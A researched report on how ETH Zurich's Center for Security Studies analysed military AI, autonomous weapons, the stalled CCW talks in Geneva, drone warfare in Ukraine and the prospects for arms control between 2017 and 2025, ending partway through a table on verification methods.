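# ETH Zurich's Center for Security Studies on military AI and arms control, 2017 to 2025

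## The Center for Security Studies and the Geneva talks on autonomous weapons

The Center for Security Studies (CSS) is a research center and think tank at ETH Zurich, a Swiss federal university of science and technology. Its staff do academic research, teach students and career officers, and advise on Swiss and international security policy. Between 2017 and 2025, several of them wrote about AI in armed forces, great-power rivalry over the technology, and whether arms control can cope with it. Over the same period, governments held formal talks in Geneva on autonomous weapons. Switzerland takes part in those talks, but the Center's analysts publish under their own names and do not speak for the Swiss government.

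### Organisation and funding

Kurt Spillmann founded the Center in 1986 and Andreas Wenger has headed it since 2002, according to a profile on village.do. On Think Tanks' directory entry, *Center for Security Studies at ETH Zurich*, still lists Wenger as leader in 2025. The Center belongs to ETH's Department of Humanities, Social and Political Sciences. The Center and the political science professors of ETH and the University of Zurich together form the Center for Comparative and International Studies.

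Daniel Möckli heads the think tank, the part of the Center that writes for policymakers. According to Swiss Re's short biography, *Daniel Möckli*, he ran policy planning at the Federal Department of Foreign Affairs from 2021 to 2024 and advised a foreign minister before that. Oliver Thränert, an arms control specialist, led the think tank earlier. The staff list in the EU Non-Proliferation and Disarmament Consortium's *Center for Security Studies (CSS) at ETH Zürich* dates from Thränert's time and includes researchers on nuclear weapons, military technology and military robotics.

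Federal money has supported the Center since it opened. The Federal Council (Conseil fédéral suisse), Switzerland's government, set out the terms for 2016 to 2019 in a request to parliament, *Message concernant un crédit-cadre pour la poursuite du soutien au Centre d'études* (2014). The Center was to get 13.4 million francs over four years, or 3.35 million a year, which was 2 million a year less than it had received from 2012 to 2014. The reduction was part of a government savings programme. ETH kept its own support unchanged, but the Federal Council warned that the Center could not build up expertise as planned in cybersecurity, space, missile defence and military technology. The cut therefore limited the Center's growth in the fields closest to military AI, shortly before its analysts began to publish on the subject.

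Schubiger (2024), in *Ausgewählte Beiträge zur Schweizer Politik*, recounts that both chambers of parliament approved the credit unanimously in 2015, though the lower house's security committee was uneasy about the savings on cyber work. The credit was for 15.4 million francs. The other 2 million was for the defence department's own peace-promotion projects.

The defence department signs a four-year framework contract with ETH, and the two sides add a service agreement each year. In return the Center supplies commissioned studies, expert round tables, workshops, briefings and training. Its clients include the department, the army and the intelligence services. Staff from the Center and the department meet regularly to match this work to what federal offices need. The Federal Council described the Center as working in full independence. This arrangement is relevant to the Center's writing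 on Swiss defence because the ministry that runs the army pays for part of the Center's work and helps to choose some of its subjects, although the analysts' conclusions are their own.

### What the Center publishes

Most of the Center's writing on military AI appeared in *CSS Analyses in Security Policy*, a series of four-page briefs in German, French and English. Each brief explains the background to one current question and, often, what it means for Switzerland. The format suits busy officials and members of parliament, but it leaves little room for method or supporting evidence, so the claims in a brief are usually summaries of arguments made at greater length elsewhere.

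*CSS Policy Perspectives* is also short, but it came out irregularly, in response to events, and each issue argues for its author's recommendations. ETH's repository lists 88 entries in the series. In one, Christine Eriksen argues that Europe needs to rethink how it manages land as wildfires get worse.

The Center for Security Studies' yearbook, *Strategic Trends*, appears only in English and gives authors more space. It interprets a few large developments in world affairs rather than surveying the year's events. According to the library federation IFLA, the yearbook is intended for policymakers, the media, academics and the general public.

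Longer studies cover one subject in detail and have a narrower readership. *Die internationale Zusammenarbeit der Schweiz im Rüstungsbereich* (Dossi, 2024), for example, covers Swiss armaments cooperation with other countries and is available on the federal armaments office's website. A study commissioned by a federal office goes first to that office and may have no other readers.

The names of the Center's publication series have since changed. In 2026 the short series is *CSS Policy Briefs*, published monthly except in January and August, and the in-depth series is *CSS Studies*.

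### An unpublished study for the federal government

One commissioned study, which the Center delivered to the federal administration in April 2019, dealt directly with artificial intelligence, technological change, and national and international security policy. The public knows of it through a report of the same year by the defence department (VBS), *Künstliche Intelligenz in der Cybersicherheit und Sicherheitspolitik*. Officials from several departments wrote that report as part of a wider federal working group on AI, with the foreign affairs and defence departments jointly in charge. Nobody from the Center was in the project group.

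At the front of the report the officials listed two commissioned studies, one from the Center and one from EPFL, ETH's sister university in Lausanne. They marked the Center's study as unpublished and not public. They also named the three published briefs on which it drew:

- Sophie-Charlotte Fischer and Andreas Wenger's 2019 proposal for a neutral hub for AI research, in *CSS Policy Perspectives*
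- Fischer's 2018 brief on China's high-tech ambitions, in *CSS Analyses*
- a 2018 brief by Marie Baezner, Linda Maduz and Tim Prior on smart protection systems for cities, also in *CSS Analyses*

So there is a documented path from a public brief to a private study to a federal report, but it is unclear how much the study shaped the report. The officials cited the study once in their text, in a footnote to a sentence about cooperation with the two federal universities. They cited the Fischer and Wenger brief where they suggested that Switzerland could develop "science diplomacy" around AI. In their discussion of autonomous weapons and arms control, they cited a University of Zurich white paper but nothing from the Center. The list shows that the government asked for the Center's analysis and had it available, but not that the analysis changed anyone's mind, least of all on autonomous weapons.

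### The terms of the debate

An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. Diplomats in the UN talks call these "lethal autonomous weapons systems", or LAWS. *Autonomy in weapons systems*, a teaching unit from the EU Non-Proliferation and Disarmament Consortium, objects to both "lethal" and "autonomous". It points out that nonlethal force can be objectionable too, as with blinding lasers, which states have already banned, and that "autonomy" suggests a machine that reasons and can bear responsibility. The unit focuses instead on which functions in the targeting cycle, from finding a target to firing at it, people have handed to a machine.

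Autonomy therefore differs from AI. It concerns who or what carries out a step, while AI is a family of techniques for carrying it out. A ship's gun that shoots down incoming missiles by fixed rules can complete the whole cycle alone without machine learning. A program that sifts sensor data for a headquarters may use machine learning heavily without controlling a weapon. The VBS project group expected AI to matter at least in such staff work, whatever its role in weapons.

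International humanitarian law (IHL), the law of armed conflict, places three main duties on those who plan and carry out attacks:

- **Distinction:** they must tell combatants from civilians, and military targets from civilian objects, and attack only the military ones.
- **Proportionality:** they must not attack if they expect civilian harm that would be excessive for the military advantage.
- **Precautions:** they must take feasible steps to spare civilians, such as checking the target and calling off an attack that turns out to be unlawful.

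Better image recognition would help with only some of this. As the EU Non-Proliferation and Disarmament Consortium points out, whether a person is a combatant can depend on context and social meaning. Humans also find this hard to judge. IHL also places obligations on people, who can be held accountable, unlike machines. If a software fault leads a weapon to kill civilians, it may be unclear who is responsible, a problem lawyers call the responsibility gap. Some researchers object even to a machine that never errs. They argue that killing a lawful combatant by algorithm reduces a human being to data points and violates that person's dignity, so compliance with IHL would not settle whether such weapons are acceptable.

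Article 36 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions requires states parties to review whether they could lawfully use a new weapon before they field it. Switzerland has written this duty into a defence department ordinance. The VBS group thought these reviews would get more complex as weapons contained more AI. It also noted that many states do no reviews, and doubted that governments could agree on standard methods and test protocols.

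Human control is the kind and degree of human involvement needed for a person to direct, and answer for, a weapon's use of force. Almost everyone in the debate favours it, but they disagree about how much is enough. The consortium's unit argues that there can be no single standard, because control depends on how engineers design a weapon and how commanders use it. A defence against incoming shells can work without a human decision on each shot if people have set suitable limits on where and when it operates. A weapon that searches for targets in a crowded place at unpredictable times needs far more human judgement.

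Having a person somewhere in the process is a weak test of human control. In 2019 General David Goldfein, then chief of staff of the US Air Force, presented a simulated attack on an enemy ship. A satellite detected the ship and other systems passed the data along. The only human decision came when a destroyer had to fire its missile. How much control that decision amounts to depends on what the person on the destroyer knew and whether they had time to doubt it.

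Strategic stability means that rival powers have little incentive to strike first in a crisis or to race for new arms. AI could weaken stability if each side fears that the other will decide and act faster, but it could also strengthen stability, since better surveillance makes preparations for war harder to hide. The VBS group mentioned both effects in 2019 and said it could not yet foresee whether AI would favour attack or defence. The consortium's unit is more worried that two automated systems might escalate a crisis before any person could step in, a risk that people in the field call "flash war".

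### Twelve years of talks in Geneva

The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) is a treaty with separate protocols on particular weapons. Its member states decided in 2013 to discuss autonomous weapons, and held informal expert meetings in 2014, 2015 and 2016. Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems* reports that in 2016 the states set up a Group of Governmental Experts (GGE), which first met in November 2017 and has held the formal talks since. Despite its name, the GGE is a meeting of government delegations, open to every CCW state. Countries outside the treaty, international organisations and campaign groups can also attend.

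At the first session, states agreed on fairly basic points: international humanitarian law (IHL) applies fully to autonomous weapons, and states remain responsible for the weapons they deploy. In 2018 the group drew up a set of possible principles and recorded four views on what to do next. Some states wanted a binding treaty, some preferred a political declaration, and some preferred more discussion of how existing law applies. Others thought IHL was already sufficient and no further legal measures were needed.

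In 2019 the GGE added an eleventh guiding principle, on human-machine interaction, and the CCW states endorsed the full list that year. Under these principles, humans must retain responsibility for decisions on the use of weapons, and developers must assess and reduce risks as they design and test a system. The principles create no new legal obligations, and states that disagreed about a treaty could all accept them.

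Progress then slowed. The group finished its 2020 work in April 2021 without agreeing on a substantive report, and it again failed to agree on conclusions in its 2021 sessions. Its 2022 report was brief. In its 2023 report, the group went somewhat further, stating that states should limit the types of targets and the duration and scope of operations, and must not deploy a system that cannot comply with international law.

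Late in 2023 the CCW states gave the group the more ambitious task of formulating, "by consensus", elements of an instrument "without prejudging its nature", which left open whether the result would be binding. That mandate runs to 2026. Under a Dutch chair, Robert in den Bosch, delegations worked on a "rolling text", a draft that the chair revises as positions shift. The November 2024 version included a ban on using autonomous weapons without "context-appropriate human control and judgement" and listed duties for states throughout a weapon's life cycle. This resembles the proposed two-tier approach, which would prohibit some autonomous weapons and regulate the rest.

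### How one state can block a result

The CCW works by consensus, which in practice means that a text passes if no delegation objects when the chair asks. States that dislike a text can let it pass by staying silent, but a single objection blocks it, however many states are in favour, because there is no vote.

The rule covers much more than a final treaty text. A single state can hold up the group's report or block the renewal of its mandate. Delegations know this when they draft, so they may weaken a sentence to avoid an objection before anyone raises one. In the 2020 round, the chair could still publish a summary listing points on which agreement seemed possible, but a chair's summary does not bind any government.

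Consensus is harder to reach on autonomous weapons than it was on blinding lasers, which the CCW states banned. Blinding lasers were a niche weapon that armed forces could give up with little loss, as the EU Non-Proliferation and Disarmament Consortium notes, whereas many militaries expect autonomy to change warfare as deeply as the combustion engine did. The United States, China and Russia all opposed a ban when the VBS group wrote in 2019, and any one of them could block it under the consensus rule.

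There is still a case for the consensus rule, because a text adopted under it has at least met no objection from the states most likely to build these weapons. Governments that wanted to ban landmines and cluster munitions gave up on consensus and went outside the CCW to negotiate treaties banning them, but the United States, China and Russia have joined neither treaty.

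## What the Center's analysts say AI changes in armed forces

The Center's analysts were writing about autonomous weapons three years before the GGE first met. By 2019 the analyst Niklas Masuhr was arguing that the public debate on "killer robots" left out important questions about how armed forces would fit AI into their organisation, equipment and daily work. The war in Ukraine has since produced evidence for his view and some against it.

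### The starting point in 2014

Bieri and Dickow (2014), in *Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems*, a brief in the *CSS Analyses* series, began with the remotely piloted drones that the United States was using for targeted killings in Yemen, Pakistan and Somalia. They expected such aircraft to become more autonomous, mostly for practical reasons. An enemy can jam or manipulate a remote-controlled drone's radio link, or use it to find the aircraft. Sending pictures back takes more bandwidth than military satellites alone could supply. Signals over long distances also arrive up to several seconds late, which hardly matters for a slow surveillance drone but could be fatal for a fast one in aerial combat.

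The Center's analysts thought autonomy would come to the air first, because there are few obstacles there. Ground robots still had trouble moving around and handling objects, and crowded cities were even harder for them. One way around this was to use swarms of simple machines that communicate with each other, so that losing a few would not matter.

Bieri and Dickow also worried about the usual safeguard of having a person approve each use of force. The operator of such a system "essentially perceives the world through the eyes of the assistance system", they wrote, and cannot work out in real time why an algorithm has suggested a particular target. The same problem applies to any software that advises a commander, whether or not it is attached to a weapon. The 2014 brief, though about weapons, already contained part of the argument that Masuhr made five years later.

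### Masuhr's brief on enabling uses

In October 2019 the Center for Security Studies published Masuhr's brief as number 251 of *CSS Analyses*. Its German title, *KI als militärische Befähigungstechnologie*, means "AI as a military enabling technology". Masuhr examined the organisational, technical and functional integration of AI, leaving aside the ethical and political dispute over autonomous weapons. In Masuhr's view, the balance between benefit and risk depends on how an armed force builds AI into its structures, equipment and tasks.

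Masuhr returned to the subject in *stratos* (2023), the Swiss army's military science journal, where he printed a modified version of the brief's table. It covers three areas of use:

| Area | Possible benefits | Risks |
|---|---|---|
| Strategic decisions | Faster and more precise assessments; a counterweight to emotion and prejudice | Less time to think in a crisis; prejudice built into algorithms; trouble for the balance of power within a state |
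| Training and organisation | Training tailored to the individual; more realistic exercises and simulations | Too much faith in AI results; cultural and staffing problems; a caste of technical specialists |
| Operations | More efficient processing of data from many sources; less staff work through predictive logistics; fewer troops at risk on supply runs | Dependence on systems that a force cannot replace in the field; supply chains without reserves; doubts about driverless vehicles in complex settings; less strategic stability |

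Most of these risks do not involve a machine opening fire. Prejudice is among both the benefits and the risks, since software might correct a commander's bias or reproduce the bias in its training data. The outcome depends on the data and on whether anyone checks the output, which is why Masuhr emphasized integration so strongly.

Predictive logistics is a good example because it sounds harmless. Suppose a brigade wants to know which of its trucks will break down next month. The vehicles record mileage and engine temperature, and the workshops record repairs. Software looks for patterns that preceded past breakdowns and uses them to forecast new ones. A staff officer orders parts based on the forecast, and the depot reduces its stocks because its staff now expect to know what the brigade will need.

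Errors can enter at every step. Tired mechanics log repairs late or under the wrong code, and these errors end up in the software's training data. If most of the records come from peacetime driving on good roads, the forecast may be far off once the trucks are overloaded and under fire. The officer sees a list that doesn't show how uncertain the forecast is, and trusts it over a mechanic who disagrees. The depot has already cut its reserves, so a wrong forecast or one destroyed convoy leaves the brigade stuck. If the network then fails, the staff may no longer know how to do the calculation themselves. Better software would fix only some of these problems. The brigade also has to be organised so that it has spare stocks and people who can work without the system.

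Researchers outside the Center have reached similar conclusions. Brookings' *Artificial intelligence in war* (2020) holds that AI's effectiveness depends on how organisations use it as well as on the technology. Machines can replace human decision makers where the problem is clear and relevant data is plentiful, but such cases are rare in war. Truck maintenance is probably one of the easier cases. *Artificial Intelligence Beyond Weapons* (2023), from UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute, notes that the UN had so far discussed military AI mainly in the GGE, although military uses go well beyond autonomous weapons.

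*Stop Saying “AI”* (2026) goes further, arguing that nobody should debate or regulate "AI" as such, in the military or anywhere else, because the word covers too many different systems. This is a fair criticism of the "killer robots" debate, but it also applies to Masuhr's category of "enabling" AI, which includes both forecasting demand for parts and advising a government in a crisis. These uses need very different safeguards.

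### First lessons from Ukraine

After the 2019 brief, the Center's *Sicherheitspolitische Trends 2021* (2020), a yearly look ahead for Swiss readers, covered the role of drones and robotics in armed forces, among other topics. Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022 then let analysts compare such forecasts with a large conventional war.

Masuhr's *stratos* article revisited his three areas in light of the war in Ukraine. He thought Ukraine's central strength was data fusion, combining information from civilian and military sensors to direct weapons efficiently, and he called this a breakthrough. Ukraine had also used simulations in planning its 2022 counteroffensives around Kherson and Kupiansk. Predictive logistics could help it cope with its patchwork of equipment types. To sustain all this, a force needs many soldiers who are good with technology, both on active duty and in the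 reserve. He also concluded that good intelligence, including commercial satellite images, is of little use if governments do not believe it.

Masuhr cautioned that the evidence available in 2023 was limited. A video of a successful strike does not show how much ammunition the attackers used or how many people they lost. Western media and analysts largely respected Ukraine's restrictions on reporting, so the public knew less about Ukrainian troops than about Russian ones. His findings are therefore better evidence that these methods were used than of how well they worked.

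In the same issue of *stratos*, Tobias Vestner and Arthur Lusenti, who are not at the Center, describe how Russia struggled to integrate robots into its forces. Russian military reformers had aimed to replace about 30 per cent of their human forces with robots. Yet robots played a minimal part in Russia's war, and Vestner and Lusenti concluded that Russia had not built them into its doctrine as fully as most experts had assumed. Most of the robotic ground vehicles that Russia tried in Syria and Ukraine had also performed poorly.

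### Kunertova on what drones can do

Dominika Kunertova, who also works on hypersonic weapons and anticipatory arms control, wrote most of the Center's early analysis of drones in Ukraine. In *The Vulnerabilities of the Drone Age*, Rogers and Kunertova (2022) had used three NATO-funded workshops to study how drones were spreading to hostile states and armed groups, and how this threatened NATO members and partners. She then turned to the war in Ukraine, where both sides used drones on a large scale.

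The main conclusion of Kunertova (2023), *The war in Ukraine shows the game-changing effect of drones depends on...*, an article for the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, was that the same drone can be very useful in one kind of fight and nearly useless in another. The Turkish Bayraktar TB2, a drone the size of a small aeroplane that costs about $2 million, did well for Azerbaijan against Armenia in 2020, which she attributed to Azerbaijan's early control of the air. Over Ukraine, neither side controlled the air, and large drones were easy targets for air defences.

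Small drones mattered more, mostly as scouts. They cut the time artillery needed to find and hit an urgent target from about half an hour to between three and five minutes. Kunertova called this evolution rather than revolution because drones already guided artillery in the 1960s, though on a much smaller scale.

Her figures on the Iranian-designed Shahed-136, a one-way attack drone, show why the "game" matters. Each costs roughly $20,000, against about $1 million for a cruise missile, and flies at only 185 kilometres an hour. Ukraine was shooting down or jamming more than 80 per cent of them. The rest, together with cruise missiles, destroyed a third of the country's electrical grid within a week and cut off power to four million people. Because so few get through, the drones are poorly suited to taking ground, but they can still terrorise a country and use up its expensive air defence missiles.

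AI plays a small part in this account. Kunertova distinguished true swarms, in which AI lets drones coordinate, from the "fake swarms" that armies get by launching many cheap drones at once. She said armed forces were thinking about AI-enabled swarms while they still had no good defence against the drones already in use.

In *The Ukraine Drone Effect on European Militaries*, she advised European forces to buy a range of drones and cost-efficient defences against them. Europe had spent two decades buying large drones for counterterrorism overseas, which she called the conflicts of yesterday. She also wanted armies to change their doctrine so that small drones work with traditional weapons, and to prepare for crowded airspace below three kilometres. Much of this advice is about integration, as in Masuhr's brief, although the drones don't need AI.

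### Capaul on drone warfare in 2025

By July 2025 the numbers were much larger. Capaul (2025), in *Drohnenkriegsführung im Ukrainekrieg*, reported that Ukraine had produced about 1.3 million small drones in 2024 and delivered them to its forces. Drones were now causing an estimated 70 per cent of casualties on both sides. The most common type, the first-person-view (FPV) drone, cost around $500. A pilot steers it using live video from its camera, usually to crash it into the target.

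Ivo Capaul, also a researcher at the Center, attributed the effect to how armies link drones together. A reconnaissance drone spots a vehicle, battle management software such as Ukraine's Delta system passes on its position, and an attack team strikes. A typical FPV team has three to five soldiers, including a pilot, someone responsible for supplies and repairs, and a commander who assigns targets through the software. The team can attack very soon after a target is detected because everyone needed is in one place. On an average day of fighting, it uses 15 to 25 attack drones, which cost $7,500 to $12,500 in total at Capaul's price, very little by military standards. Of 62 Ukrainian combat brigades he examined, at least 43 had their own drone company or battalion.

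The result was a hardened front that somewhat resembled the Western Front in the First World War. Drones find and destroy armoured vehicles so reliably that large mechanised attacks have become very difficult. They are good at stopping an enemy advance but do little to help their own side advance. Kunertova wrote in 2023 that low-tech drones like those from Iran would not have a major military impact on the war, but by 2025 cheap drones as a whole clearly had. Her point that drones cannot take ground, however, has proved largely right.

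Capaul drew lessons for Western armies, including Switzerland's. He saw promise for small states that plan to defend themselves by denying ground to an attacker, though even they would need some ability to break through an enemy's drone network. He thought armies had to start building practical skill at once, because drones and countermeasures change too fast to wait for the technology to mature before buying it. He considered drone detectors and mobile jammers the most urgent purchases. Capaul relied partly on interviews with Ukrainian soldiers and acknowledged that their accounts could be subjective. He also warned other armies not to simply copy Ukraine, which fights the way it does partly because it is short of people and equipment.

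### The case for concentrating on weapons

These findings also support an argument against Masuhr's shift of attention. Both armies now use jammers to cut the link between pilot and drone, and in some sectors jamming stops FPV drones altogether. One answer is a drone that can find its own way to the target when the link fails. In 2014, Bieri and Dickow already expected this pressure towards autonomy. Capaul listed AI-based steering, fibre-optic cables and frequency-hopping radios as ways around jamming, but added that the effect of AI-based steering was not yet fully noticeable at the front.

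The best figures on the advantage come from *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, a March 2025 study by Kateryna Bondar for CSIS, a think tank in Washington. According to Bondar, autonomous navigation raises the share of successful strikes from 10–20 per cent to 70–80 per cent, so a force may need one or two drones per target instead of eight or nine. Target recognition software can lock on from an average of one kilometre in combat, up from 300 metres, and a soldier can learn to use some of these systems in half an hour. The software comes in small modules with cheap chips, which manufacturers can fit to many kinds of drone.

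An army that is short of soldiers but has huge numbers of drones has good reason to give software more of the work, because needing one pilot for each drone limits how many it can fly. Software that already recognises a tank could also be allowed to choose which tank to attack. AI is also arriving in weapons outside Ukraine. GIDS (2026), a German military think tank, counts a decision to equip Bundeswehr units with loitering munitions, which circle over an area before they strike, among Germany's first procurement projects in military AI. A mistaken strike on civilians leaves no time for correction, unlike most mistakes in logistics, even serious ones.

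### How much autonomy Ukraine uses

Bondar's study also contains the strongest evidence against this case. She found that full autonomy was not yet present on the battlefield, mainly because the technology was not good enough. Ukrainian systems typically did not find, select and engage targets entirely on their own, and people still made the decision to attack. In 2024 Ukraine began buying 10,000 AI-enhanced drones, about half of one per cent of the nearly 2 million drones it built that year. (Capaul's lower figure covers small drones delivered to the forces.) Ukraine carried out its first attack without infantry in December 2024, near the village of Lyptsi, using dozens of ground robots and FPV drones, all remotely controlled.

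AI had advanced much further in intelligence work. CSIS reports that it replaces 99 per cent of human labour in extracting intelligence from sound and text. Masuhr thought the public debate overlooked this kind of use.

These numbers need some caution because Bondar's sources were Ukrainian officials and Ukrainian and American manufacturers, many of whom had something to sell. A strike with autonomous navigation counted as a success if it landed within a "reasonable radius" of the target, which is a generous standard. The figures also only go up to early 2025, and drones and countermeasures change too quickly in this war for them to be a safe guide to the end of 2026.

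On the evidence up to 2025, Masuhr was right about where most of the effect came from. The drones that caused most of the casualties were remote-controlled, and cheap production, trained teams and shared data together made them so deadly. His distinction between enabling uses and weapons has held up less well. Target recognition is an enabling technology when it helps an analyst sort through drone footage, but the same kind of software inside an FPV drone can steer it through the last kilometre of an attack. Such a drone is an autonomous weapon system in the sense used in Geneva if the software picked the target, but not if the pilot picked it before the link failed, and the two kinds of drone may look exactly alike.

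## Great-power rivalry, strategic stability and the prospects for arms control

In *Künstliche Intelligenz*, number 220 of *CSS Analyses*, Sophie-Charlotte Fischer (2018), then a doctoral student at the Center, examined China's plan to lead the world in AI by 2030. She wrote the brief more than a year before Masuhr's and focused on competition between states rather than the use of AI inside armies.

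### China's plans and weak points

According to Fischer, China's leaders recognised the importance of AI in 2016, when AlphaGo, a program from Google DeepMind, beat the professional Go player Lee Sedol. In July 2017 the State Council, China's cabinet, published a plan to catch up with the United States by 2020, overtake it by 2025 and lead the world by 2030. Fischer found the goals ambitious and the methods vague. She thought the plan was mainly a signal that the party leadership had made AI a priority.

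Ministries soon added some detail. The industry ministry set product targets for 2018 to 2020 in eight areas, including connected vehicles and facial recognition. The science ministry invited bids to develop an AI chip that would outperform one made by the American company Nvidia.

China linked AI development to its armed forces through "military-civil fusion", a national strategy since 2013 that pools the resources of the army, private companies and universities to develop technologies with both civilian and military uses. Fischer thought this could give China an important advantage over the United States, where companies' commercial interests are more separate from government strategy. The Chinese army did not yet have a coherent concept for AI, but she expected AI to be useful for combining and analysing data, advising commanders and making weapons more autonomous.

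According to Fischer, China's two main weaknesses were that it could not make the most powerful AI chips and had too few AI specialists. China acknowledged both in its plan. The United States still led in investment, patents and number of AI companies, but she thought its lead was shrinking, partly because of its own choices. The Trump administration had archived a 2016 research plan and cut the White House science office's staff by three quarters, and its immigration policy made it harder to recruit talent.

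Zeng (2020), in *China’s Artificial Intelligence Innovation*, argues that the Chinese plans come mostly from domestic actors competing for resources, with economic motives, rather than from a bid for geopolitical power. Fischer's remark that the plan was vague fits this reading fairly well. If Zeng is right, the plan is weaker evidence of what China intends to do with its armed forces, although the army could still use whatever the companies build.

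Fischer doubted that governments could keep AI within their borders, because specialists and capital move, researchers publish their results, and AI itself is intangible. Chips are an exception, since they are physical goods and depend on equipment that few countries can make. In October 2022 the United States restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China, including chips made elsewhere with American equipment. The restrictions hit one of the weaknesses that Fischer had described in 2018.

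Lamberth and Scharre wrote in *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence* (2023) that these controls, if successful, would shut China out of the most advanced AI. They also explained that the controls could fail because better algorithms reduce the computing power needed for a given result, and because running a leaked or openly released model takes far less hardware than training it.

Chinese companies have kept releasing strong models with downloadable weights despite the controls, but they are still short of computing power because Chinese AI chips are weaker than Nvidia's best and Chinese factories make fewer of them.

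### The place of AI in Strategic Trends

The Center's yearbook contains much less direct discussion of AI. The 2018 volume includes a chapter by Severin Fischer on technology and geopolitics, but the technologies it covers are fracking, solar cells and batteries.

Michael Haas (2019) came closer to the subject. He argued that the West was rapidly losing the advantage in military technology it had held since the 1970s, because its competitors were adopting new technologies and copying or offsetting its strengths. He advised Western governments to slow this process where they could and to adapt to having little of their lead left. The chapter's abstract does not mention AI. *Strategic Trends 2019* (2019), from the Geneva Centre for Security Policy (GCSP), announced a public discussion in Geneva with the chapter as one of its two main topics.

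All four chapters of *Strategic Trends 2020* (Haas, Larsen and colleagues, 2020) are about China. In the chapter on war, *US-China Relations and the Specter of Great Power War*, Haas and Masuhr (2020) concluded that a war between the United States and China remained unlikely but was no longer a remote prospect. The chapter covers missiles, air bases, shipyards and blockades, but its main text does not mention AI, even though Masuhr had published his brief on military AI six months earlier.

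Haas and Masuhr described a danger that matters for any technology that speeds up attacks. China's army has merged the command systems of its conventional and nuclear long-range missiles. If the United States bombed command centres on the Chinese mainland to protect its ships from conventional missiles, it would also weaken China's nuclear deterrent, and Beijing might then use nuclear weapons for fear of losing them. Haas and Masuhr also doubted that American and Chinese ideas about managing a crisis would work well together. American thinking dates from the Cold War, while Chinese observers seemed more confident that they could control escalation.

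Later volumes covered both regional politics and technology. *Strategic Trends 2021* (Carlson, Kamasa and colleagues, 2021) examined regional security from Turkey to Japan. GCSP's announcement for *Strategic Trends 2022* lists hypersonic weapons and the future of nuclear arms control among that year's themes, and Kunertova, Oliver Thränert and the nuclear policy researcher Névine Schepers among the speakers. In *Strategic Trends 2023* (Carlson, Fischer and colleagues, 2023), Sophie-Charlotte Fischer described how the United States was trying to deny China critical technology through export controls coordinated with allies. Schepers wrote in the same volume about extended deterrence, a nuclear power's promise to protect its allies.

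*Strategic Trends 2025* (2025) announced chapters on the "securitization of digital capabilities" and on critical technologies in great-power competition. CSDS (2025), a research centre in Brussels, described the second subject as the control and cooperation needed in developing advanced technologies.

The yearbook's abstracts for 2020, 2021 and 2023 list no chapter on AI or autonomous weapons, and the announcements for 2022 and 2025 do not mention AI. The yearbook seems to have focused more on who controls critical technologies than on how AI might behave in a crisis. The fullest argument about AI's behavior in a crisis comes from outside the Center.

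### How autonomous weapons could make a crisis worse

Physicist Jürgen Altmann and political scientist Frank Sauer argued in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Strategic Stability* (2017) that autonomous weapons would endanger stability even if they complied with humanitarian law. Both men belong to the International Committee for Robot Arms Control and favour a ban.

The Center's analysis began with arms races. Building a nuclear weapon takes special materials and a large state programme, which outsiders can watch and obstruct. Autonomy is mostly software, which people can copy or steal, and the sensors it needs are getting cheaper because carmakers want them too. So if one leading state deployed autonomous weapons, others could follow quickly, and they would feel pressure to do so because a machine that waits for a human decision loses to one that doesn't. Robert Work, then US deputy secretary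 of defense, said in 2016 that the United States would not delegate lethal authority to machines, but conceded that it might have to reconsider if a competitor did.

Altmann and Sauer then considered a crisis in which two hostile swarms of drones are close to each other. The software on each side has to respond to signs of attack within a fraction of a second, or the swarm may be lost. If one drone's sensors mistake a glint of sunlight for a rocket flame, its swarm evades or fires. The other swarm reacts, and fighting may have begun before any officer knows about it. The two sides cannot test for this in advance because neither will show the other its software.

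Something similar has happened with commercial software. In 2011 the pricing algorithms of two Amazon sellers reacted to each other and drove the price of an out-of-print biology textbook to $23.7 million. In the "flash crash" of May 2010, high-speed trading programs contributed to a collapse of share prices in New York, which stopped when automatic circuit breakers suspended trading. No authority can impose similar circuit breakers between states. During the Cold War, both superpowers received false warnings of nuclear attack, triggered by things such as sunlight reflected off clouds. People had time to check these warnings because even ballistic missiles took 10 to 30 minutes to arrive.

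Autonomous weapons might also tempt a government to attack deliberately. Swarms would be cheap, put few soldiers at risk and be hard to defend against, which together favour whoever strikes first. They could also threaten nuclear forces by finding submarines or damaging antennas and sensors. An attacker might doubt that this would destroy the other side's whole arsenal, but the possibility would make nuclear powers more nervous. Combined with the merged Chinese command systems that Haas and Masuhr described, the threat to nuclear forces is probably the most serious part of the argument.

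Altmann and Sauer reasoned from analogies and Cold War history because nobody had seen two autonomous swarms fight each other. They argued that a machine-speed spiral could arise only if both sides had autonomous weapons. In Ukraine, people were still making the decision to attack in early 2025, so the war has not tested this idea. It has supported what they wrote about proliferation, since manufacturers there fit navigation and targeting software to cheap drones.

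Commanders also have an incentive to keep people in the process, as Altmann and Sauer acknowledged, because an autonomous swarm that goes wrong could destroy friendly forces faster than anyone could stop it. Their caution depends largely on whether this incentive outweighs the fear of being slower than the enemy. Work's remark suggests that it might do so in peacetime, but not once a rival stopped waiting for human decisions.

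### What stands in the way of limits

Megan Lamberth and Paul Scharre, who studied arms control since the nineteenth century, judge an agreement's prospects by whether states want it and whether they can carry it out. States weigh a weapon's military value against how cruel, indiscriminate or destabilising it seems. Although nuclear weapons are far more horrible, chemical weapons are much closer to abolition because they are less useful. An agreement is easier to carry out if its rules are clear, few countries have to join, and governments can reliably comply and check on each other.

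AI does badly on most of these points. Fischer described much of the dual-use problem in 2018, and Lamberth and Scharre compare AI to electricity. A ban on all military AI would be like a nineteenth-century agreement not to industrialise. But states did regulate particular products of industry, such as poison gas and submarines, so they might be able to restrict particular uses of AI. Altmann and Sauer likewise wanted to prohibit a military practice without banning the technology, as states did with blinding lasers.

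Private companies also make arms control harder. Fischer and Wenger (2019) observed that large technology firms had taken the lead in AI because they had the computing power, data and money to attract the best researchers. A treaty would bind states, which would then have to control firms whose products they need. But in August 2017, 116 leaders of AI and robotics companies signed an open letter urging the UN to do more about arms control for autonomous weapons.

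Verification is harder still. Altmann and Sauer pointed out that the difference between a remotely controlled drone and an autonomous one could be a single checkbox on a screen. They and Lamberth and Scharre discuss several ways around this:

| Method | How it would work | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Inspecting software | Outsiders examine the code in a weapon | Inspections reveal weaknesses to rivals, and a state can change the code afterwards |
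| Limiting visible features | States ban all small armed drones, for example, whether autonomous or not | States must give up more than the capability that worries them |
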